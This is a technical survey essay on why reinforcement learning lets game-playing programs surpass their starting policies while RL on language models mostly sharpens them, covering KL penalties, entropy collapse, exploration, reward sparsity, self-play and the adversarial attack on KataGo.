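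$$\bar\pi(a)=\frac{\lambda_N\,\pi_\theta(a)}{\alpha-Q(a)}$$

where α is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) gives an intuitive description of this policy: it makes the search's selection score equal for every move, so that no move deserves another visit more than the rest.

In the position from the last section, the network gives the better move, B, a probability of 5%. B's value is 0.5, and move A's is 0.1. After 100 simulations, the formula gives B a probability of 77%, while the search has given it 70% of the visits. After 1,600 simulations, both figures are about 94%.

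The formula also shows a weakness in the search. If B's prior were 0.0001, the optimum after 1,600 simulations would still give B about 94%, but by the earlier calculation the search would not yet have tried B, so it would have no value for B to put into the formula. Grill and colleagues identify this problem for moves that need many simulations before their first visit. They replaced the visit counts with the exact solution, and the modified program outperformed AlphaZero's method on Atari games and simulated control tasks, particularly when the search was short.

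Each time AlphaZero's network learns to copy the search, the new network becomes the reference for the next search. Because the reference is updated each time, a KL penalty toward it slows each change without tying the program to the random play it started from.

### Training without the penalty

Language models also sharpen when trained without the KL penalty, so the penalty does not seem to explain sharpening. DAPO and Oat-Zero both leave it out, and DAPO 32B and Oat-Zero 7B were among those that fell behind their base models on AIME24 when given enough attempts. The GRPO run in which Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 on the test problems fall from 69.1% to 63.9% had no penalty either.

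They also tested the penalty directly by adding a KL term with a coefficient of 0.001 to their GRPO setup. With the term, pass@1 was similar but pass@128 was much lower.

A penalty that held the policy close to the base model should have preserved the base model's high pass@128, but this one didn't. The penalty also isn't the main cause of lost coverage, because the runs without it lost coverage too. The test covers one coefficient on one model, and Yue and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so the size of the drop may be partly chance. The result is still evidence against relying on a small KL penalty to preserve variety.

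Dymetman offers an explanation of why policies narrow with or without the KL penalty. Without it, the objective is the average reward. A policy that always gives the same correct answer scores 1, as does one that spreads its probability over a thousand correct answers. The reward doesn't favor the second, so the variety that survives depends on chance in sampling and on how the network shares its parameters.

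With the penalty, the objective does favour variety. As β shrinks towards zero, π* approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with all its wrong answers removed and its correct ones in their original proportions. The difficulty is that a real network usually can't represent the filtered model exactly, and so training has to choose among imperfect approximations. He uses an example with five possible answers, three of them correct:

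| | Base model | Policy that keeps the mix | Policy that concentrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer 1 | 0.10 | 0.186 | 0.05 |
| Correct answer 2 | 0.22 | 0.409 | 0.05 |
| Correct answer 3 | 0.18 | 0.335 | 0.88 |
| Wrong answer 1 | 0.25 | 0.028 | 0.01 |
| Wrong answer 2 | 0.25 | 0.042 | 0.01 |
| Total correct | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Divergence from base model | 0 | 0.44 | 1.22 |

At β = 0.1, the policy that keeps the mix scores 0.93 − 0.044 = 0.886, and the concentrated policy scores 0.858. At β = 0.01, the concentrated policy scores higher, with 0.968 against 0.926. Below a β of about 0.064, the concentrated policy's five extra points of accuracy outweigh its larger KL penalty for lost variety.

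Reducing β to get a more accurate policy can therefore push training towards a handful of correct answers, even though the ideal optimum at the same β keeps them all. Dymetman illustrates the effect with toy models and has not shown that it happens in large language models, but it fits Yue and colleagues' finding that accuracy rose while coverage fell. Dymetman suggests training with a different divergence that rewards a policy for covering all of the filtered model's answers, and he co-authored the work that tests this approach.

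Concentration is probably not the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature, which spreads its token probabilities more evenly, until its outputs were as varied as the base model's (from 0.6 to 0.9 on AMC23). The trained model did slightly better than at its normal temperature but still trailed the base model across the pass@k curve, so the added randomness did not bring back the solutions that training had made rare.

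### Small steps and unchanged weights

A subtler version of the argument holds that policy-gradient training keeps a model near its start even with no KL penalty in the objective. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the best-developed case for this in *The Path Not Taken*. They argue that a "KL leash" in effect limits each update, because the update reweights answers the current policy already produces, whereas supervised training moves the model towards text from an outside source.

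The cap on update size that PPO introduced, and that GRPO and DAPO kept, also helps keep the policy near its starting point. If the cap holds the ratio between each token's new and old probabilities within 1 − ε and 1 + ε, then the divergence between the new and old policies is at most the average answer length times −ln(1−ε). The bound is tighter for small steps, and Zhu and colleagues found that the divergence stayed bounded in a DAPO run without a KL penalty.

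With ε = 0.2 and answers of 1,000 tokens, the general bound comes to about 223. Raising a success rate from one in a trillion to near certainty needs a divergence of only about 28, so a single update could in principle make a practically impossible answer reliable without violating the bound. Real updates are far smaller, but training makes hundreds or thousands of them, and a limit on each step does not limit their sum. The proof also assumes that the cap holds exactly, whereas the cap only removes the incentive to move past it. Zhu and colleagues cite other researchers for the stronger claim that the final policy also stays close to the base model.

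Their own measurements concern the network's parameters. They compared released models with the versions they started from and counted the weights whose stored values had not changed at all:

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | imitation of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning | 2.8% |
| The resulting distilled model | long reinforcement learning (ProRL) | 38.4% |
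| Qwen3 8B | reinforcement learning with GRPO | 79.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | imitation | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | reinforcement learning with GRPO | 68.3% |

Across all the models, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while imitation left less than 19% unchanged. Much of this difference comes from rounding, because the models store weights in a 16-bit format that cannot record very small changes. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate to make the changes larger, most of the weights that had seemed unchanged did change.

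The pretrained network strongly influences where reinforcement learning makes its changes. One comparison used five models that different groups had trained from the same 1.5B starting model, with different data and algorithms. In the network block reported, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55% to 60%, against the 37% to 47% expected by chance. Another test rearranged the internal weights of two layers before training, without changing the model's output. After training, the overlap with an undisturbed run fell to chance level in those two layers and stayed high elsewhere.

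That is good evidence that the starting model shapes the training, but it doesn't show that the trained model can do nothing new. A small change to a network's weights can alter its behaviour considerably, and a large one can leave it unchanged, as the rearranged layers show. The comparison with imitation supports the weaker conclusion that training on a stronger model's worked solutions moves the parameters further and can also enable the model to solve problems that the base model could not.

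### Close to the start and still much stronger

A policy that stays close to its starting point on each token can still succeed where the starting policy never did, because divergence adds up over the steps of a rollout. To raise a success rate from one in a trillion to 0.9, a policy needs a total divergence of at least 24.5, or about 0.025 per token over an answer of 1,000 tokens. Changing a token's probabilities from 50–50 to 90–10 produces a divergence of 0.37, so one such change every fifteen tokens would add up to that total, and the two models would be almost the same on a typical token.

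The same arithmetic applies to AlphaStar. By the earlier estimate, its imitating Terran policy would beat an opponent rated 6,048 about once in 9,000 games, while the final policy wins half of them. The KL divergence between the two policies must therefore be at least 3.9 per game against that opponent. A game involves thousands of actions, so the average per action could be around a thousandth. The true figure is certainly higher, because a policy doesn't control its opponent's moves, but a penalty on departures from human play still allows much better play.

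AlphaStar kept this penalty throughout its training, with the imitating policy as a fixed reference. Vinyals and colleagues tested what it contributed in their reduced one-map experiment, which also used a single pairing of races and a limited number of training steps. They rated each version on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0:

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None: reinforcement learning from a random start | 149 |
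| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitating policy, no penalty | 1,020 |
| The same with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same with the penalty and rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the imitating policy without the KL penalty and 464 points with it. A gain of 464 points corresponds to winning about 94% of games against the imitating policy. The last row adds a description of a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which the player built buildings and units, and small rewards for following that strategy. The version without human data was weaker than the game's easiest built-in opponent, which was rated 418.

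The penalty apparently helped because it kept many strategies in use. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries to build aircraft without knowing how to use them, it plays worse, and reinforcement learning teaches it to stop trying. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build and use an air force well. The imitating policy already contains that strategy, and the penalty for departing from the imitating policy keeps training from eliminating the strategy before the new policy has learned to use it. For the same reason, the programs that searched for weaknesses in AlphaStar's main policies were regularly reset to the imitating policy's parameters.

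The experiment shows that a policy can surpass its starting policy by a wide margin even with a fixed penalty for moving away from it. Longer training without the penalty might have closed the gap, and a rating measures a policy's strength, not the range of strategies it can use. Still, because the language models discussed above narrowed with no penalty at all, KL regularization is unlikely to be the main cause of sharpening.

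Staying close to human play can also help a program cooperate with people. In Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances, a program that learns only from copies of itself can develop habits that human partners don't understand. In 2022, researchers at Meta AI introduced piKL, a search method that maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty for departing from a policy that imitates human players. They then used a version of piKL in self-play to train Diplodocus, an agent that plays Diplomacy without written messages.

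Two Diplodocus agents played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, ranging from beginners to experts. Both had a higher average score than every other participant who played more than two games, and they came first and third in a rating based on the results. The researchers deliberately kept the human reference because a strong move in Diplomacy is often one that other players can recognize and cooperate with.

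## Exploration when the space of outputs is vast

AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play preserved strategies that random variation would almost never have rediscovered. Language models may face a harder version of this problem. Yue and colleagues suggest in an appendix that reinforcement learning stays within a model's existing abilities because of how the policy explores, or tries outputs unlike its usual ones. There are so many possible answers that a network with random parameters would practically never write a correct one and earn a reward. Pretraining makes reward reachable by concentrating the policy's probability on sensible text, some of which is correct.

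Pretraining also limits what the policy explores. Almost every answer it samples during training is already likely under the base model. Answers far from these are usually nonsense and earn no reward, so the policy gradient raises the probability of correct answers that were already likely. Yue and colleagues call the pretrained policy a double-edged sword for this reason. They suggest this limit on exploration as a possible cause of sharpening, but none of their experiments isolates it.

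### Counting games and answers

The AlphaGo paper estimates that a Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn and that a game lasts about 150 turns. That makes 250¹⁵⁰ possible games, or about 10³⁶⁰. The same count for language depends on which tokens we include.

| | Choices per step | Steps | Possible rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, any legal move | 250 | 150 | 10³⁶⁰ |
| Written answer, any token | 50,000 | 1,000 | 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ |
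| Written answer, tokens the model is likely to choose | 1.3 | 1,000 | 10¹¹⁴ |
| StarCraft II, any action | up to 10²⁶ | 1,000 | up to 10²⁶⁰⁰⁰ |

The second row consists almost entirely of gibberish that no pretrained model would write. The third row uses the policy's entropy, the average over tokens of

$$H=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln\pi(a\mid s)$$

The perplexity of a policy's own output is e^H, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among. At a perplexity of 1.3, close to what Yue and colleagues measured for a trained 7B model, a 1,000-token answer has about 10¹¹⁴ typical forms. That is far fewer than the number of possible Go games, but a trained Go policy also typically plays only a small fraction of those games. If it in effect chose among three moves per turn, it would have about 10⁷² typical games.

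StarCraft has the largest space in the table. Vinyals and colleagues put the number of possible actions at up to 10²⁶ per step, as many as there are possible sequences of five or six tokens. AlphaStar still surpassed its starting policy, so size alone cannot explain the difference between games and language.

AlphaStar's results support only half of Yue and colleagues' explanation. In the reduced experiment, reinforcement learning from a random start did much worse than imitation alone, so the human prior did make useful play reachable. But the prior did not confine the policy afterwards, even though training penalized every departure from it.

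### Why games may still be easier to explore

Each game used to train AlphaGo's value network included one random legal move. After such a move, both sides can still finish the game and score it by the rules. A random token in a written solution, however, usually makes no sense, and the model has to continue from it.

Suppose a policy explores by replacing 1% of its choices with random ones. In a Go game where it makes 75 moves, it plays no random move about 47% of the time, and rarely more than two. In a 1,000-token answer, it inserts ten random tokens on average, and only one answer in 23,000 has none. A model can often recover from one random token, but probably not from ten. Yue and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they raised the sampling temperature. Above 1.0, the base model's performance fell because its text became less coherent.

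Language models therefore explore mostly by sampling from their own probabilities. This keeps the text coherent but also keeps the samples close to what the model already writes.

Go openings also repeat exactly across many games, and later positions share local shapes. When AlphaGo Zero's value network learned that a shape was good, its estimates improved for similar positions, including ones the program had never reached. It could then evaluate an unfamiliar move without playing the game to the end. Mathematical solutions share steps too, but RLVR normally has no dependable estimate of how good an unfinished answer is, so a promising idea that ends in an arithmetic error gets the same zero reward as nonsense. DeepSeek tried to train such an estimator for its search and failed.

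These differences are plausible explanations, but nobody has tested them against each other. Random legal actions are also not enough for exploration in StarCraft, because almost no random sequence of them builds a working air force.

### Entropy collapse

Exploration also shrinks during training. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, with no KL penalty or reward for variety. Entropy fell sharply at first, then kept falling towards zero. The first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the total drop in entropy and 76% of the total gain in performance. By step 800, both figures were above 90%.

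Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve linked accuracy R to entropy H:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. GRPO and two other algorithms produced the same curve on Qwen2.5 7B. If a were 0.5 and b were 1, a policy would score about 25% at an entropy of 0.4 and 50%, its maximum, at an entropy of zero. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

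On this account, the policy gains accuracy by becoming less varied, and it stops improving when its variety runs out. Cui and colleagues say their results conditionally support the claim that the base model sets a ceiling, but they attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning itself. They also caution that experiments with other models, or with training data from outside the policy, have shown different patterns. Their curve shows average accuracy, so it does not show how many problems a model could solve with many attempts.

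Some of the entropy lost in training does not improve accuracy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* finds that the cap on update size in PPO and GRPO, at its usual settings, reduces entropy even when rewards are random. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models with more severe entropy collapse are also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy less well.

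Rewarding a likely token lowers entropy, and rewarding a rare one raises it. Take two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.33. If training moves the likely token to 0.95, the entropy falls to 0.20. If it moves the rare token to 0.2, the entropy rises to 0.50. Cui and colleagues found that, through most of training, a token's probability was positively related to the push it received, so the updates mostly favoured tokens that were already likely.

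The plain policy gradient can make a rare correct answer rarer. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly by a common method 30% of the time and by a rare method 0.1% of the time, and spreads the rest evenly over 699 wrong answers. The average reward is 0.301. By the formula used earlier for the two-move position, the average push on an answer's raw score is 0.21 for the common method but only 0.0007 for the rare one. Both scores rise, but the common method's rises so much more that the rare method's probability falls.

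An answer gains probability only if its raw score rises by more than the weighted average rise across all answers. After one update of this size, the common method's probability rises by about 15%. The rare method's probability falls by about 6.5%, almost exactly as much as a wrong answer's, even though the verifier always accepts the rare method. The plain policy gradient differs from the idealized sharpening that Wu and colleagues analysed, which multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor.

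Losing the rare method does no harm on this question, because the common method also solves it. But the model uses the same parameters for every question, so it also becomes less likely to solve questions that need the rare method.

The temperature test by Yue and colleagues, described in the last section, shows that lower entropy only partly explains the lost coverage. On AMC23, at a temperature of 0.6, the trained model's entropy was 0.22, while the base model's was about 0.47. This difference reduces the number of typical 1,000-token answers from about 10²⁰⁴ to about 10⁹⁶. Raising the trained model's temperature to 0.9 closed the entropy gap but improved pass@k only slightly.

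The partial recovery makes sense, because raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely whether or not they are useful. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a token that opens a neglected method and a token that makes no sense are each 100 times less likely than the most likely token. At 0.6 each is about 2,150 times less likely, and at 0.9 about 170 times. The higher temperature makes the model more likely to try the neglected method, but it raises the chance of the nonsensical token by the same factor.

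### What the base model has to cover

How much must a base model already contain for reinforcement learning to find a good policy in a reasonable time? Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, answer this mathematically for a simplified class of models. They separate the number of answers that the verifier must score from the number that the model must generate. The second depends on what they call the coverage coefficient:

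$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\max_{x,\,y}\;\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here π₀ is the base model and π* is the best policy under KL regularization. If π* gives an answer a probability of 0.5 and the base model gives it 0.00001, the coefficient is at least 50,000. The coefficient is roughly the number of answers we must sample from the base model to get a good one by chance.

Foster and colleagues prove that, leaving constants aside, any algorithm in their framework must generate at least

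$$\min\left\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\;e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

answers, where R_max is the range of the reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The second term is the limit that the penalty puts on raising any answer's probability. It is the same factor of about 22,000 as in the last section when β is 0.1, and about 485 million when β is 0.05.

In the proof, one answer is correct and a vast number are wrong. An algorithm can search blindly through the possible parameter settings, whose number grows exponentially with the number of parameters, or it can sample from the base model until the correct answer appears. To avoid both, it must have the verifier score a large share of all possible answers.

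A better exploration algorithm can greatly reduce the number of answers that need checking. PPO and similar methods explore passively, scoring whatever the policy samples. Foster and colleagues propose SpannerSampling, which draws many answers from the base model but at first sends the verifier only those that differ enough from answers it has already scored. The number of scored answers then no longer depends on the coverage coefficient, but the number of generated answers still does. This helps most where checking is slow or expensive, as with human judges or long formal proofs. In ordinary RLVR, checking an answer means comparing two numbers, which takes almost no compute, so generating the answers is the bottleneck.

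Exploring one step at a time can also reduce the amount of text a model has to generate. Suppose a solution needs ten decisive steps and the base model takes each one with a probability of 0.1. The model would write the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If an algorithm could return to any point in the answer and tell whether the latest step was good, it would need about ten tries per step, or a hundred in total. Foster and colleagues prove a similar result under additional assumptions, including that the algorithm can restart from earlier states. Go programs have always been able to return to earlier positions and evaluate moves, whereas language models can restart from any token but usually can't tell whether a step was good.

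The proofs cover linear softmax policies, which resemble a language model with every layer frozen except the last. The lower bound also describes a worst case, in which wrong answers provide almost no information about the right one. Real problems have more structure, so a model that has learned to solve easy problems may be able to solve harder ones of the same kind, even if its starting policy would never have sampled their solutions.

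### New combinations of old skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with a task that could not have appeared in the model's pretraining data. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters, for example by removing adjacent duplicates, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. A problem's level is the number of nested functions, so working out func_2(func_16(x)) is a Level 2 problem.

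Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned the individual functions by imitation. The researchers showed it each function's definition, kept its correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts and trained the model on the resulting 116,000 or so examples, so that it had to know from memory what each function did. In the next stage they split the functions into two sets, trained the model on problems built from one set and tested it on combinations of functions from the other. They rewarded only a correct final string and used no KL penalty.

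| Training in the next stage | Level 2 accuracy | Level 3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Imitation of the model's own correct Level 2 answers | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on Level 2 problems | 64% | 27% |

The model trained by reinforcement learning on Level 2 problems also reached about 15% at Level 4, up from about 1%. A separate model classified the errors on Level 3 problems. Before this training, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting entirely. Afterwards none did, and most of the remaining errors came from misapplying a single function.

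These gains remain when both models get the same number of attempts. Yuan and colleagues gave a model trained on a mixture of Levels 1 and 2 up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On easy problems, its lead over the starting policy shrank as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues also found. At Level 5, the lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that such gains don't show up on the usual benchmarks because the base models can already solve most of the problems.

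However, training did not have to discover a Level 5 solution, because the researchers discarded every problem on which all 16 sampled answers failed. The model learned only from problems it could already solve some of the time, yet what it learned carried over to problems far beyond the starting policy's reach. The experiment therefore contradicts the claim that a policy can never leave its initial support (the outputs it produces often enough to be seen in a given number of attempts). It is still consistent with the claim that training can begin only if some rewarded outputs lie within that support.

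The carry-over weakened with depth. If the 64% at Level 2 came from two independent steps, each would succeed 80% of the time, and three such steps would give 51% at Level 3. The model got 27%. The skill did transfer to another task, Countdown, where a player combines given numbers to reach a target. After training on nested string functions, with no reinforcement learning on Countdown itself, the model's accuracy with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%. A model that had never learned Countdown's basic steps got no benefit.

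Other experiments disagree about how much a model must know beforehand. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on individual skills but almost always failed on problems that needed two skills together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of composed problems in training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation with the finding that training on composed problems also improves individual skills, while training on individual skills transfers only weakly to composed problems.

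*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' result. In its experiments, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five arithmetic sub-problems improved the models only when their earlier supervised examples had included some two-part chains. Without those examples, the models did not improve, even though they could solve each sub-problem separately. The results may differ because of how often the models received a reward. Yuan and colleagues trained on two-part problems, which a model can sometimes solve before it has learned to combine skills reliably. Such a model solves chains of three to five parts far less often, so it has fewer successes to learn from.

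Sampling more correct answers does not seem to be what makes reinforcement learning effective here. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) used an artificial language of rewriting rules, with pretraining data that was known exactly. Imitating the model's own successful answers produced many shortcuts, a large share of which broke the rules. Reinforcement learning concentrated on valid combinations of steps, which the model then reused. These combinations emerged only if pretraining had already organized the basic steps into procedures, even weak ones, rather than just teaching the steps separately.

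Nearly all of this evidence comes from small, artificial tasks, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge about their own. Real mathematics problems may depend more on choosing a plan than on carrying it out. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable at executing solutions they already knew, while poor planning created a "coverage wall" on unfamiliar problems. That would explain why the string-function models improved so much, since the nested expression gives them the plan and they need only follow it from the inside out.

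### Methods that widen exploration

Developers have tried to explore more answers during training, most simply by sampling more per question. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, eight answers include a correct one about 8% of the time, and 32 answers about 28% of the time. When Yue and colleagues used 32 answers per question instead of 8, pass@128 improved, though the base model still overtook the trained one with enough attempts. The 32-answer run lasted only 220 steps, so part of its advantage may reflect less training.

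Cui and colleagues restrain updates to the likely tokens that would otherwise be pushed the most. One of their methods, Clip-Cov, skips the update for a random share of these tokens, and the other, KL-Cov, applies a KL penalty only to them. The *Recipe* documentation for the training library verl reports that the two methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% on a 7B model and 6.4% on a 32B one. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds a bonus to the advantage for tokens where the model is uncertain. It finds that words such as "because" and "however", which often connect steps of reasoning, tend to have high entropy.

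The verl figures are average scores, which sharpening alone could raise. Methods like these can slow the loss of rare correct answers, but they can't reward an answer that the model never writes. Foster and colleagues also prove, for their simplified models, that changing the training objective isn't enough to make exploration efficient in both verification and generation. SpannerSampling avoids this limit by drawing extra samples from the base model each time it produces an answer.

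The better evidence at large k comes from changing the problems or the starting material. Yuan and colleagues' composed problems produced a lead that grew with the number of attempts, and the curriculum method described earlier raised pass@256 by giving the model a teacher's guidance on problems near its limit. *Composition-RL* (2026) also composes problems, joining two ordinary training questions so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second. On chains of three questions, this raised a 4B model's average accuracy from 40% to 69% and a 30B model's from 58% to 78%. The models became much more reliable at longer chains, but because these figures average eight attempts per problem, they don't establish whether the base models could have solved the same chains with a thousand attempts.

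## Reward sparsity and the self-play opponent

A policy that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from, however widely it explores. But sparse reward alone cannot explain why self-play surpassed its starting policies while RLVR mostly sharpens. RLVR gives one pass or fail for an answer that may run to thousands of tokens, and Go likewise gives one result for a game of about 150 moves. QZero learned from such results and went from random play to the level of a strong amateur without any search.

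Self-play in games and reinforcement learning on language models differ in how often the policy succeeds. A random Go policy wins about half its games against another random policy, whereas even a good pretrained language model fails the hardest maths problems almost every time.

### How much one result can teach

If a policy succeeds with probability p, the average information in one pass-or-fail result, measured in bits, is

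$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The result of a game carries one bit of information, the maximum, when a win and a loss are equally likely, and almost none when the result is nearly certain in advance. In self-play, exactly one side wins each game of Go, so the win rate averaged over the two sides is always one half, however well the policy plays. As long as the rules do not strongly favour one colour, every result carries close to one bit.

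The same pattern appears in GRPO, where a group of answers teaches the policy something only if it contains both a success and a failure. With eight answers, the chance of that is 1 − p⁸ − (1−p)⁸:

| Success rate | Bits per result | Chance that a group of eight has both a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 57% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 | 0.08% |

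At a success rate of one in 10,000, a policy would need about 680 attempts to get as much information as one evenly matched game provides. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* uses the term "zero-advantage groups" for groups in which every answer fails. The reward adds nothing to the update for these groups, so if the recipe includes a KL penalty, their only effect is to pull the policy back towards its reference. GRPO gives a rare success a large weight, but this helps only when a success is sampled.

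The figures in the table are upper limits, because each result depends on many decisions and gives little information about any one of them. Suppose a Go policy chooses equally often between two moves, one of which wins 55% of the time and the other 45%. One game then gives about 0.007 bits of information about which move is better. Suppose a language model chooses equally often between two first steps, only one of which can lead to a solution, and solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts. One attempt then gives about 0.0001 bits about which step is right. A game therefore gives about seventy times as much information about a slightly better move as an attempt gives about a step the solution requires.

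### An opponent that keeps pace

The information formula gives the same value for p and 1 − p, so a problem that the model solves 99% of the time teaches it as little as one it solves 1% of the time. As a model improves on a fixed set of problems, more of them become too easy to be useful, while the model may still be unable to solve the hardest ones.

A fixed opponent in a game has the same drawback. Once a policy is 800 Elo points ahead, it wins about 99% of its games, and each result gives about 0.08 bits of information. AlphaGo Zero climbed thousands of points, far more than that gap. In self-play the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so the games stay close without anyone setting their difficulty. This makes self-play an automatic curriculum, a sequence of tasks that gets harder as the learner gets better. The idea is much older than AlphaGo. *A Survey on Self-Play Methods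 in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a 1959 checkers program as the famous example of an agent that trains against its most recent version.

A Go program also gets little signal to learn from when its opponent is far stronger. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained new policies from random parameters to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. A random network would have lost almost every game against the finished KataGo, so they first trained against early versions, moved to a stronger version whenever the new policy's win rate passed a threshold, and then let KataGo search more deeply. Their networks also learned from lost games, because KataGo's training method has the network predict extra details, such as which player will own each point on the board.

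### What the two-player guarantee promises

Self-play in Go has a second advantage, which comes from game theory. Let u(π, σ) be the average result of policy π against policy σ, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, when each plays both colours equally often. In a finite two-player zero-sum game there is a policy π* for which

$$\min_{\sigma}\,u(\pi^*,\sigma)=0$$

No opponent can beat π*, which game theorists call a minimax or equilibrium policy, on average. In rock-paper-scissors, π* chooses each option a third of the time. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built poker programs that beat top professionals, describes the guarantee this way in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Noam Brown*.

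Whether self-play finds this policy depends on how the training works. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that only learns to beat its latest version can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back forever. The proofs of convergence cover idealized procedures such as fictitious play, from 1951, in which each new strategy is the best response to the average of the opponent's earlier ones. The average strategy over time, rather than the latest strategy, approaches the equilibrium. AlphaGo did something roughly similar by training against randomly chosen earlier versions of its policy.

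An equilibrium policy is guaranteed only not to lose on average. Brown points out that in poker, it wins less from a weak player than a policy that targets the player's mistakes, but a policy that targets mistakes can itself be exploited.

The guarantee does not hold with more than two players. Course slides by Drabent explain that in a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, and a player can safely use a strategy from one equilibrium even if the opponent uses a strategy from another. With three players, a strategy from one equilibrium can do badly when the others follow a different one. The slides mention Pluribus, a multiplayer poker program whose creators tested it against humans but had no theory of why its strategy should be sound.

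Cooperation breaks the guarantee even with only two players. Suppose two players each get a point if they go to the same one of two cafés. Through self-play, one pair of programs may learn to always choose the first café, and another pair the second. Both pairs score perfectly, but a program from one pair will always fail with a partner from the other. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* observes that most language tasks are at least partly cooperative.

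A maths problem has no opponent, but developers could create one by having one model pose questions and another answer them. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a June 2025 interview, Brown says he doubts that this would work as it did in Go. He notes that the poser could ask for the product of two 30-digit numbers, which is hard for the models but not worth learning. The game would be zero-sum and might have an equilibrium, but a policy that plays it well need not be good at mathematics.

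The poser also has no incentive to match its questions to the solver's ability. If it scores a point whenever the solver fails, its best questions are the ones that the solver always fails, and the solver learns nothing from groups in which every answer is wrong. In Go, both sides play the same game, so when one improves, so does the other. Rewarding the poser for questions that the solver answers correctly half the time would fix the difficulty of the questions but not their quality.

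Brown agrees that language models have followed AlphaGo's path so far, with long reasoning before an answer taking the place of search before a move. They lack the self-play step, and Brown says that "this is where the AlphaGo analogy breaks down", though he immediately softens this to say that the step will be harder than it was in Go. According to notes on a talk he gave in October 2025, *Lecture 06* (2025), he said that people's intuition about self-play is "overfit" to games like Go and chess.

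### KataGo and the limits of the guarantee

In practice, even a superhuman Go program can remain far from the minimax policy, although Brown's interview describes convergence to it as guaranteed. KataGo learns by self-play with tree search, much as AlphaZero did. Wang and colleagues attacked a version trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days. They trained an adversary network only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network during its own search but could not see that network's parameters.

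The first adversary used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and beat the version without search in 99.9% of games. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo that blocked this strategy and trained a second adversary with about 14% of KataGo's compute. The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo to be much stronger than any human. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

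An equilibrium policy would have won at least half of its games against any opponent. KataGo won fewer than 3% against an adversary weak enough to lose to human amateurs. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often that estimate falls only one move before the capture. One member of the research team, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program without a computer's help.

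KataGo's self-play probably missed this weakness because both sides shared it. If both copies misjudge ring-shaped groups, neither deliberately sets a trap around one, so neither loses games to the mistake. The win rate stays at one half and doesn't reveal the problem. An evenly matched opponent provides a steady signal, but only about the positions the two copies reach.

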